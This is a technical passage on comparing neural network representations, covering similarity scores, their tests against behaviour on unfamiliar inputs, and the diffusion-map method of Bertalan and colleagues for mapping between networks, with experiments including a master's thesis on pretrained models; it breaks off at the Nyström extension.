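Before fitting a mapping, researchers usually compute a *similarity score*, a single number for how alike two representations are on a given sample of inputs. A score takes little compute, requires no training and gives some idea of what kind of mapping to try. But it only describes the inputs in the sample, so a mapping can fail completely on other inputs even when the score is high.

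### Four scores

We run networks A and B on the same $n$ inputs. A's activations form a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and B's form a matrix $Y$ in the same way. We subtract each column's mean so that constant shifts don't matter.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

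$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb).$$

CCA then finds the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean of the pairs' correlations, *mean CCA*, runs from 0 to 1.

*Procrustes distance* measures how closely a rotation or reflection can bring one representation to the other. First rescale $X$ and $Y$ so that the squared entries of each add up to 1. Then

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|XR - Y\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

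where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of singular values. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 when no neuron in A correlates with any neuron in B.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (linear CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

This is the same as making a table for each network that lists the inner product between the representations of every pair of inputs, then taking the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The result also runs from 0 to 1.

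*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares which inputs are close together. Let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose representations in A are closest to that of input $i$, and $N_B(i)$ the same for B. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Each score ignores certain differences between representations, so a perfect value suggests a particular kind of mapping:

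| Score | Changes it ignores | Mapping that a perfect value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | Affine |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Rotation or reflection with one scale factor |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Rotation or reflection with one scale factor |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | The same, plus any bending that leaves the neighbour lists unchanged | Possibly nonlinear |

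High mean CCA with low CKA therefore suggests fitting an affine mapping rather than a rotation. If the neighbours match but mean CCA is low, a nonlinear mapping may be worth trying. A mapping can exist from A to B without one existing from B to A, but none of the four scores distinguishes the two directions. The accuracy of a stitching layer can also serve as a score, but only after the layer has been trained.

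### The same networks on different inputs

The folding example from the previous section shows how much a score depends on the sample. Each network has one feature, $x$ in A and $v = -(x-0.25)^2$ in B, and in that case linear CKA is the squared correlation. For inputs spread evenly over an interval with midpoint $m$ and half-width $h$, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(m-0.25)^2}{(m-0.25)^2 + h^2/15}.$$

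The neighbour scores below are for a large sample and a $k$ much smaller than $n$.

| Inputs | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes distance | Mutual neighbours | Slope of best line from $x$ to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to $0$ (training) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| $-1$ to $1$ | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| $0$ to $1$ | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.75 | $-0.5$ |
| $0.5$ to $1$ | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | $-1$ |
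| $0$ to $0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

Between 0 and 1, CKA is fairly high at 0.79, but the relation has changed sign, so a line fitted on the training interval rises there while B's feature mostly falls. Between 0.5 and 1, CKA is even higher than on the training interval, yet the same line is badly wrong. A high score in a region means that you could fit a simple mapping there, but a mapping fitted elsewhere may still fail.

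Low scores can mislead too. The fold is exactly in the middle of the range from 0 to 0.5, so the correlation there is zero, even though $v$ is still an exact function of $x$. The neighbour score of 0.50 is more informative because it reflects the collision in B, where half of each input's neighbours come from the other side of the fold.

A similarity score computed on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together can hide a breakdown on the unfamiliar ones. If 99% of the sample comes from the training interval and 1% from the interval between 0 and 1, CKA is 0.91, even though the relation reverses for that 1%.

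Pooling familiar and unfamiliar inputs can produce a high score even when the two networks' representations are unrelated on the unfamiliar ones. Suppose we compare one feature from each network, and both features average 0 on familiar inputs and 10 on unfamiliar ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. The two features match perfectly on familiar inputs and are unrelated on unfamiliar ones. CKA is 0 on the unfamiliar inputs alone, but $(25.5/26)^2 = 0.96$ on an equal mix of both, because nearly all the variation in the mix comes from the difference between the groups.

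Researchers need to compute scores separately for each region of inputs, and should use the same number of inputs in each because small samples inflate the scores. For two unrelated layers of $p$ independent neurons with equal variance, linear CKA on $n$ inputs is about $p/(n+p)$ instead of 0. With 500 neurons, that's about 0.05 on 10,000 inputs but 0.5 on 500. CCA is affected more, because its correlations will generally all be 1 if either layer has at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ and recomputing the score gives a baseline for unrelated representations.

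It also helps to report how much each representation varies in the region, because mean CCA, CKA and the rescaled Procrustes distance all ignore overall size. If both representations have become nearly constant there, the score reflects only the small variation that remains.

### Testing scores against behaviour

By 2021, researchers had several similarity scores that disagreed on basic questions, such as which layers of two networks were most alike. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt checked these scores against how the networks behave. They argued that a good score should respond to changes that affect behaviour and ignore changes that don't.

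They start with a collection of representations that differ in some controlled way, such as the seed or the layer, and take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For every other representation, they record its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. They then compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps, which is 1 if larger distances always go with larger gaps and near 0 if they are unrelated.

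The study tested Procrustes distance, linear CKA and PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations. Most of the networks were versions of BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors.

PWCCA and CKA each failed one of two simpler initial checks. Changing the random seed affected the PWCCA score more than large changes in depth did. Layer 7 of one BERT scored as further from layer 7 of another, trained from a different seed, than from any other layer of its own network.

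CKA can miss large changes in a representation. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer (its directions of variation), starting with the smallest, until each measure showed a bigger difference from the original layer than it shows between networks trained from different random seeds. CKA crossed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance crossed it at 85% and PWCCA at 55%.

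Both failures follow from the formulas. Suppose two representations each have a strong direction with typical activity 10 and a weak one with typical activity 1, and that the strong directions match while the weak ones are unrelated. Linear CKA is 0.9999, because it weights directions by the fourth power of their activity size. Mean CCA is 0.5, because it counts both directions equally. If the weak direction is noise, CKA should give it little weight. But if the probe being transferred depends on that direction, the mapping is useless despite the high CKA.

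The full tests produced these rank correlations:

| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's pretraining seed and layer | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT's pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
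| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network's training seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The last four rows are about out-of-distribution accuracy. In the first, Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test pairs share words, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores partly tracked these differences in accuracy, even though the researchers computed them on ordinary sentences.

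No score was much use in the last three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less in these tests, or because differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together.

Since the scores were always computed on familiar inputs, the failures show that similarity on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The scores might predict behaviour better if computed on the unfamiliar inputs, but this design doesn't test that.

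### Later benchmarks

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the comparison to 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. No score was best in every case. Across their six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

Their accuracy test uses ordinary test data, so it doesn't repeat the out-of-distribution part of the 2021 study. It shows that accuracy is a coarse measure to check similarity scores against. For ten BERT models that differed only in their random seed, CKA had a rank correlation of $-0.06$ with differences in accuracy but 0.48 with differences in output probabilities.

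Another of the tests comes closer to scoring representations on unfamiliar inputs. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks on data with artificial clues, which matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance depending on the group. They then compared the networks on inputs with random clues, a real change for networks that had learned to rely on them. A score does well if it rates networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups, and a perfect result is 1. On ResNet18, an image network, linear CKA and Procrustes distance both reached 1.00. On BERT they reached only 0.38 and 0.43, while three neighbour-based scores reached 0.64. The right inputs can therefore make differences between networks easy to detect, at least for some kinds of network.

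Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reran the hardest language tests from 2021 with a score that combines several layers. They turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk among the inputs. They then multiply the resulting tables from several layers, which keeps the closeness those layers share, and use CKA to compare the two networks' products. Compared with the best older score they tested, the rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.41 on antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 on numerical reasoning. Even 0.41 leaves most of the ordering unexplained. The method also can't combine too many layers, because multiplying many tables loses the differences between inputs.

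### Nearly the same outputs, different representations

Two networks can have dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities, a finer measure than accuracy, are nearly the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this for a common way of measuring how close the probabilities are, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

They study networks whose last step compares the final hidden representation $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers, with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible label $y$:

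$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Many image classifiers and language models have this form. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

When the probabilities of two such networks are exactly equal, the representations must match up to a linear map. Pick a reference label $y_0$. The formula gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)^\top \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big),$$

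so equal probabilities make the right-hand side equal in both networks. Choose $M$ labels whose vectors $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ for the second network. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top.$$

The linear mapping $A$ doesn't depend on the input $x$, so it works for every input on which the two networks' probabilities agree. On any other input, its error is $(L^\top)^{-1}$ times the difference between the networks' log-probability ratios. If two networks agree exactly on familiar inputs, the mapping between their final layers therefore breaks down exactly where their outputs differ, but this isn't guaranteed for earlier layers.

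Trained networks never agree exactly, however. The usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, averaged over inputs:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence weights each label by its probability, so unlikely labels add little to it. If one network gives a label a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the other gives it $10^{-9}$, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but that label adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. Because the representations depend on the logarithms, they can differ a great deal even when the divergence is small.

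The proof uses two networks whose label vectors lie on a circle, with each label's inputs clustered around its vector. The second network has the labels in a different order, but each cluster moves with its label, so both networks choose the same label for every input. Lengthening all the label vectors pushes nearly all the probability onto that label in both networks, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The clusters stay in different orders, however, and for a suitable reordering no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. In a two-dimensional example, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

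A nonlinear mapping could still translate between the networks by treating each cluster separately, because the clusters have only moved to new positions. But there would be little basis for mapping an unfamiliar input whose representation lies between two clusters, because those clusters may not be neighbours in the other network.

Nielsen and colleagues found similar shuffling in practice. They trained ten classifiers from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two numbers in the final representation. Automobiles were always next to trucks, and cats next to dogs. But one network had trucks between automobiles and ships, while another had them between automobiles and horses. These two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between them was only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is too large for the pair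 to be an example of the near-zero divergence in the theorem. Representing ten classes in two dimensions probably also makes shuffling more likely than in a normal network.

Closeness does carry over under a different distance, which compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. Its main term is

$$\max_y\ \mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right],$$

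where $\mathrm{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation over inputs and $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$. If the full distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$. That measure never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is only informative when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.001 for 500. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55.

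In a toy problem, wider networks had more similar representations by this distance. The networks classified points in a plane by their angle, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons and 20 seeds for each width. Both the average distance and its spread between seeds fell as width increased. It's unclear how far this extends to large networks, since the networks tested were small and had two-dimensional final representations.

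In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. The *logits* are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before they become probabilities, shifted to average zero over the labels. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two networks' logits, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2, \qquad \text{mean CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu},$$

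where $\mu$ is the $M$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the first network's logits. The average is over the training distribution, so even a tiny logit distance promises nothing about a region that the training data rarely reach.

If every label's probability is at least some $\tau$, a small KL divergence limits the logit distance, but the bound is too loose to be useful. It multiplies the divergence by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. With 100 classes, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.01, so this factor is at least about 8,500.

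The choice of distance matters in distillation, where one network learns by imitating another. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, students trained to minimise KL divergence from a teacher reached 48% accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.52 with it. Students trained to match the teacher's logits had similar accuracy, 49%, but a mean CCA of about 0.76. On a set of bird images, linear probes could barely recover attributes such as crest colour from the KL students, although the teacher represented them clearly. The logit students kept much more of this information. But the KL students also had a larger KL divergence from the teacher on those images, so part of the gap may come from how well each objective trains.

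## Fitting a mapping through shared intrinsic coordinates

Fitting a mapping directly takes many matched pairs of representations, but Bertalan and colleagues proposed a method that needs very few. It describes each network's activations in *intrinsic coordinates*, which depend on how the inputs vary and not on the network. The two descriptions then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which a researcher can find from a few matched inputs.

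The finished mapping from network A to network B has three parts:

$$T = \psi^{-1} \circ O \circ \phi.$$

The function $\phi$ turns A's activations into A's intrinsic coordinates. The orthogonal matrix $O$ rotates or reflects them into B's intrinsic coordinates, and $\psi^{-1}$ turns those into B's activations.

### Choosing the neurons

The method uses at least $2d+1$ neurons, Whitney's number, so that each input produces a different combination of activations. A pair of inputs has $2d$ degrees of freedom, and requiring a neuron to respond equally to both removes one. With $2d$ neurons, isolated pairs of inputs can still share the same activations, like the front and back views in the figure-of-eight example. One more neuron generally separates those pairs too.

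Bertalan and colleagues illustrate this with random polynomials $p(x) = x(x-2a)$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, with $a$ drawn at random from the same interval. A single polynomial folds at $x = a$, so it has the same value at $x$ and $2a - x$. Three together distinguish all inputs with probability one. Two are already enough here, because different inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the same value only if $x + x' = 2a$, which can't hold for two different values of $a$. The third is needed for a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing the functions.

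Neurons with constant output do not count towards the $2d+1$, and every earlier layer must also be wide enough. When these conditions hold, the chosen neurons determine every other activation in the network, so a mapping between the two sets of chosen neurons is enough to reconstruct the rest.

### Distances that don't depend on the network

The next step is to recover the distance between two inputs from the activations alone. Ordinary distance between activations doesn't work because each network stretches the distances between inputs differently.

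The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced a suitable correction in 1936. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a set of measurements, the Mahalanobis distance between two of them is

$$d(h, h')^2 = (h-h')^\top C^{-1} (h-h').$$

Under the Mahalanobis distance, a difference of 10 in a direction where the data typically vary by 10 counts the same as a difference of 1 in a direction where they vary by 1. *Wasserstein Mahalanobis Distances for Recovering Latent Geometry* (2026) explains that this is ordinary distance after an invertible linear change of coordinates. It can so undo a linear distortion. *Mahalanonbis Distance Informed by Clustering* (2017) tested this on hidden points observed only through a linear function, and the Mahalanobis distances had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances between the hidden points.

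A network is nonlinear, so its stretching changes from input to input, and one covariance matrix cannot undo it everywhere. The solution is to use a separate matrix for each input. Around each input $x_i$, the researcher samples a small neighbourhood of inputs that spreads equally in all $d$ directions, with variance $\sigma^2$. The network turns this round cloud into a stretched cloud of activations. If $J_i$ is the Jacobian at $x_i$, the stretched cloud has covariance

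$$C_i \approx \sigma^2 J_i J_i^\top.$$

The method then measures the distance between activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ with both local matrices. In the form that *LOCA* (2020) gives,

$$d_M(h_i,h_j)^2 = \tfrac12 (h_i-h_j)^\top \big(C_i^{+} + C_j^{+}\big)(h_i-h_j) \approx \frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The approximation works because $h_j - h_i$ is roughly $J_i(x_j-x_i)$ for nearby inputs, and the pseudoinverse $C_i^{+}$ cancels the Jacobian. $C_i$ has no ordinary inverse because it is the covariance of $2d+1$ neurons and has rank at most $d$. The network no longer appears on the right-hand side, so networks A and B give approximately the same distances. Bertalan and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which only rescales the distances.

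As an invented example, suppose A has the activation $3x$, B has the activation $x^2$, and $\sigma = 1$. For the inputs 1 and 1.1, A's activations differ by 0.3, and dividing by the slope of 3 gives a distance of 0.1. B's activations differ by 0.21. B's slope is 2 at one input and 2.2 at the other, which gives 0.105 and 0.095, and the formula combines these into 0.1003, close to A's 0.1. The formula is only reliable for short distances, however. For the inputs 1 and 2, it gives B a distance of 1.19 instead of 1.

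A researcher with access to the network's weights may not need to sample. Automatic differentiation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $J_i$ directly.

### From short distances to coordinates

A *diffusion map* turns these short distances into coordinates for the whole sample. First, it converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_M(h_i,h_j)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

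The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ determines which points count as close. Bertalan and colleagues set it from the median squared distance between a point and its tenth-nearest neighbour. Distant pairs get a similarity near zero, so their unreliable distances have almost no effect. The algorithm also divides $K_{ij}$ by the row totals for $i$ and $j$, which stops densely sampled regions from distorting the result.

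Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, interpret such a table as a random walk. A walker at point $i$ moves to point $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$, which is $K_{ij}$ divided by the total of row $i$. An eigenvector of $P$ assigns a number $\psi_k(i)$ to each point so that

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\,\psi_k(j) = \lambda_k\,\psi_k(i).$$

The average over the walker's next positions is therefore the current number multiplied by $\lambda_k$. An eigenvalue near 1 belongs to a quantity that changes slowly as the walker moves, such as position along the data's longest direction. The first eigenvector is constant and carries no information. The diffusion map after $t$ steps uses the others:

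$$\Psi_t(i) = \big(\lambda_1^t\psi_1(i),\ \lambda_2^t\psi_2(i),\ \dots\big).$$

Two points are close in these coordinates if many short chains of neighbours connect them. Coifman and Lafon ran the procedure on shuffled pictures of the word "3D" seen from different angles. The first two coordinates arranged the pictures by the two angles of rotation.

The simplest case is inputs along a line segment of length $L$. With dense sampling, the $k$-th eigenvector approaches $\cos(\pi k s/L)$, where $s$ is the position along the segment. The first eigenvector, $\psi_1$, orders the inputs along the segment. The second is $2\psi_1^2 - 1$, which adds no information, and the algorithm of Bertalan and colleagues discards such redundant eigenvectors.

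The cosine flattens near both ends of the segment, so positions there are harder to recover. An error of 0.001 in $\psi_1$ shifts the recovered position by about 0.03% of the segment's length in the middle, but by up to 1.4% at an end. A mapping built this way is therefore least precise at the edge of its sample.

### Why only a rotation or reflection remains

If two networks give the same distances, they also give the same similarities, random walk and eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors can still differ in two ways. The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, and if several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, any rotation among them is equally valid. On a square, for instance, left–right and up–down variation have the same eigenvalue, so one network's map may be rotated relative to the other's. An orthogonal matrix can represent both kinds of difference.

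The researcher finds the matrix $O$ by minimising the squared distance between $O\phi(h_i^A)$ and $\psi(h_i^B)$ over a few matched inputs. This is the same alignment problem as in the Procrustes distance, and its solution is $O = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_i \psi(h_i^B)\,\phi(h_i^A)^\top$. In one dimension, $O$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$.

Without the Mahalanobis distance, a diffusion map would still produce a sensible curve or surface for each network. But the two could differ by any smooth distortion, and a few matched inputs cannot determine which one. In this method, the neighbourhoods provide most of the information that a conventional fit takes from matched pairs.

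The last step, $\psi^{-1}$, maps B's coordinates back to activations. By default, the published algorithm uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which finds the sampled point with the closest coordinates and returns B's activations there. One smoother method, used in *On the Parameter Combinations That Matter and on Those That do Not* (2021), runs a second diffusion map on the coordinates and uses its eigenvectors as a basis for functions of those coordinates, including the original data.

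### The four experiments

Bertalan and colleagues tried the method on four pairs of networks. All used tanh units except the horse networks, which used ReLU units with a sigmoid at the output.

| Experiment | Neurons per layer | Training examples | Neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 1-1-1 and 1-8-8-8-1 | 10,240 | 512 |
| Different inputs | 1-3-1 | 900 | 990 |
| Vector fields | 2-5-5-5-2 | 3,600 | 100,000 |
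| Rotating horse | Convolutional, with a bottleneck of 6 | 1,943 images | 649 |

Of the two networks trained on the left half of the parabola, the smaller has a single hidden neuron, so its output can only rise or only fall as $x$ increases. The larger network's output changes direction. The researchers could map the two outputs onto each other invertibly on the training interval and slightly beyond it, but not over the whole range from $-1$ to $1$.

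They then replaced the outputs with hidden activations, using one neuron from the smaller network and all eight from the last hidden layer of the larger one. This restored the mapping over the whole range. The change made no difference for the smaller network, because its output and its hidden neuron determine each other, so the improvement came from using eight of the larger network's neurons instead of its single output.

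The fitting set also covered that whole range, so the result shows that a mapping exists outside the networks' training interval, but not that a mapping fitted only inside the interval would work outside it.

**Different inputs.** Both networks approximated $-(x-0.25)^2 - 1$, one on inputs from 0 to 1 and the other on inputs from 2 to 4. The rule linking each input to its partner was

$$S(x) = 2 + 2x + \frac{\sin(4\pi x)}{3\pi},$$

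which stretches some parts of the interval five times as much as others. The researchers sampled neighbourhoods for the first network and passed them through $S$ to get neighbourhoods for the second. The sampled points themselves did not have to match. Using three neurons from each network, the Mahalanobis version gave almost the same embedding twice, apart from a change of sign. With ordinary distance, the two embeddings were distorted relative to each other. The sample ran from 0 to 4 in the first network's inputs, well outside its training interval, and the embeddings still agreed.

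**Vector fields.** These networks take a point in a square, with both coordinates between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, and return a velocity. In the first network's field, points spiral towards a circle of radius 1. The second network learned the same field in distorted coordinates. Since $d = 2$, the researchers read five neurons from each network, and computed the Jacobians by automatic differentiation. Embedding 100,000 points for both networks took 20 minutes on one processor core. The embeddings matched up to a rotation, except for some problems at the edges of one.

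**Rotating horse.** In the two-camera case, the researchers rendered a model horse from above and from below through three-fifths of a full turn, at 64 by 64 pixels. They trained a denoising autoencoder with a six-number bottleneck on each camera's pictures. To translate a picture from the first camera, they encoded it, found the nearest point in the second network's diffusion map, and decoded the corresponding activations with the second network. The decoded picture showed the horse from the second camera's angle and turned when the original turned. Two matched pictures were enough to determine the sign.

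Each neighbourhood in the horse experiment contained 431 pictures. If consecutive pictures were a tenth of a degree apart, as the paper's division of the circle suggests, a neighbourhood spanned about 43 degrees, or a fifth of the whole range. The method worked even though the neighbourhoods were far from infinitesimal.

Only the parabola experiment shows a mapping breaking down. The horse and vector-field mappings stayed within the networks' training ranges, and the mapping between different inputs didn't fail anywhere in its sample. The evidence for all four mappings is mainly visual. The paper reports the networks' training errors but no numerical error for any of the mappings, including near the edges.

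### Pretrained speech and text models

In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Constructing Transformations Between Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Stroescu (2022) applied the method to larger networks and tested the mappings by joining two networks. The first network runs up to a chosen layer, the mapping translates its activations, and the second network continues from there. Stroescu states that the thesis focused on building working combinations rather than on proving two networks equivalent.

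Stroescu first repeated the parabola experiment, mapping only hidden activations and again fitting over the whole range from $-1$ to $1$. On 1,024 test inputs, the mean squared error in the final output was $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ for the mapping into the larger network and $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the one into the smaller network. The aligned intrinsic coordinates agreed much less closely, with a mean squared difference of about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$.

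The outputs could be better than the alignment because of a change to the last step. Stroescu fitted a smooth interpolating function from A's aligned coordinates to B's activations on the matched samples, instead of inverting B's diffusion map on its own. This function corrects any remaining misalignment at those samples, and with smoothing turned off it reproduces them exactly, whether or not the two embeddings agree. The thesis therefore tests whether the whole chain can predict B's activations, but it barely tests the claim that a rotation is enough.

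Stroescu also left the constant eigenvector out of the alignment step because it had been interfering, and matched it separately with a single scale factor.

The other experiments used existing networks. Two detected faulty blades on a mowing machine from vibration data, one built on an LSTM (a layer that processes a sequence step by step) and the other on a transformer. Wav2Vec2 transcribes English speech, and Speech2Text2 translates English speech into German text. XLNet and RoBERTa are language models, here trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives the best result for each mapping, measured as accuracy on the true labels for the vibration networks and as agreement with the target network's normal answers for the others.

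| Mapping | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration transformer to LSTM | 88.3% | LSTM alone: 87.9% |
| Vibration LSTM to transformer | 84.3% | Transformer alone: 96.6% |
| Speech2Text2 to Wav2Vec2 | 89.7% | – |
| Wav2Vec2 to Speech2Text2 | 69.7% | – |
| RoBERTa to XLNet | 96.6% | Always "negative": 93.2% |
| XLNet to RoBERTa | 89.2% | Always "negative": 60.8% |
| Wav2Vec2 to XLNet | 65.4% | Always "negative": 93.4% |

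The vibration results are the most convincing. Faulty and normal recordings were almost equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. The second network received only zeros as its own input, so all its information about the recording came through the mapping. The weaker result when mapping into the transformer is also to be expected. The LSTM layer produces one number per time step, and the mapping had to predict 16 of the transformer's 64 values from that one number. Stroescu filled the other 48 with the average of those 16.

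In the speech and text experiments, the second network also received the real input, and Stroescu says the results depended on this, so they can't show how much information the mapping carried. The 96.6% agreement with XLNet also looks better than it is, because XLNet classified only 6.8% of the test texts as positive. The mapping's answers differed from XLNet's on 17 of 500 texts, while a constant answer would have differed on 34. In an earlier run with 100 texts, the mapping scored 86% and a constant answer would have scored 94%.

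The last row was an attempt to build a new tool that judges the sentiment of speech. It called 40% of the recordings positive, while XLNet called only 6.6% of the matching texts positive, so it matched XLNet much less often than a tool that never answered "positive" would have. It did pick up some of the sentiment, though. If the 40% is exact, the two figures imply that it labelled about nine in ten of XLNet's positive texts as positive. But XLNet was also reading the text, so the mapping may not be the reason. The activations were also poorly paired. The mapping matched the first step of the speech with the first unit of the text, the second with the second, and so on, although these usually come from different parts of the sentence.

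None of these tests used inputs chosen to be unfamiliar. The thesis shows that the computation can run on pretrained networks, but it adds no new case of a mapping breaking down.

### Neurons and neighbourhoods in practice

Any $2d+1$ generic neurons work in principle, but Bertalan and colleagues warn that some choices bend the surface of activations much more than others and make the computation less stable. How to choose the neurons remains an open question in their work. The local covariances give some guidance, because a singular value near zero means the chosen neurons hardly respond to changes along some input direction.

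Local covariances also help when $d$ is unknown. *Nonlinear Intrinsic Variables and State Reconstruction in Multiscale Simulations* (2013) estimates the rank of the covariance around every point. If the rank is the same everywhere, the paper takes this as a sign that the measurements contain enough information and uses the rank as an estimate of $d$. If the rank drops in some region, the representation may have lost an input direction there.

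Even when the rank is constant, distant inputs can share a representation, and the diffusion map will then treat them as the same point. In the earlier invented example, A's feature was $x$ and B's was $-(x-0.25)^2$. Over the range from $-1$ to $1$, A's embedding would be a segment of length 2. B's would have length 1.25, because inputs beyond the fold at $x=0.25$ share points with earlier inputs. No reflection can match the two segments. Failure to align is therefore a useful warning, unless a flexible final interpolation hides it.

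Misalignment can also occur when the two networks' neighbourhoods don't correspond in both shape and size. In the experiment with different inputs, if the second group had sampled evenly in its own units instead of passing the first group's neighbourhoods through $S$, its distances would have differed from the first group's by a factor between 0.67 and 3.33, depending on the position, and the embeddings would not have matched. The test would then show a difference even if both networks were perfect. Bertalan and colleagues say that sampling consistently is a nontrivial part of the work and suggest that laboratories collect neighbourhood information along with their data.

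The choice of neighbourhoods also determines which kinds of variation count as important. *Data-Driven Reduction for Multiscale Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2015) analysed data with one slowly changing variable and one that fluctuated quickly. The first diffusion coordinate followed the fast variable when neighbourhoods were based on ordinary distance, but the slow one when they were based on the Mahalanobis distance.

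Consistent neighbourhoods are particularly hard to produce for text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way an angle can. Stroescu added random noise to each model's own word vectors, and acknowledged that the two sets of neighbourhoods are not guaranteed to correspond.

Another problem with the vibration experiment was that the noise varied all 600 numbers of a recording independently, so it had more directions than the mapping had input activations in any version of the experiment. The Mahalanobis formula then measures only the part of an input difference that the chosen neurons register. This part generally differs between networks, so the argument for a rotation no longer applies. The speech mappings also had too few samples. Because memory was limited, Stroescu estimated the covariance of 128 neurons from neighbourhoods of 75 points, so the estimate's rank is at most 74.

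High intrinsic dimension is the most serious limit. In the vector-field experiment, 100,000 points gave about 316 in each direction across the square. In ten dimensions, the same number would give about three in each direction, and most nearest neighbours would be too far apart for the distance formula. Photographs and sentences probably vary in many more than two ways. Bertalan and colleagues suggest that the local conformal autoencoder from *LOCA* may help, because it replaces the diffusion map with a trained network and appeared to extrapolate well in experiments.

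### New inputs beyond the sample

A diffusion map gives coordinates only to the points used to build it, so a mapping needs a rule for new ones. The standard rule, the *Nyström extension*, reuses the eigenvector equation. For a new point $\bar x$,

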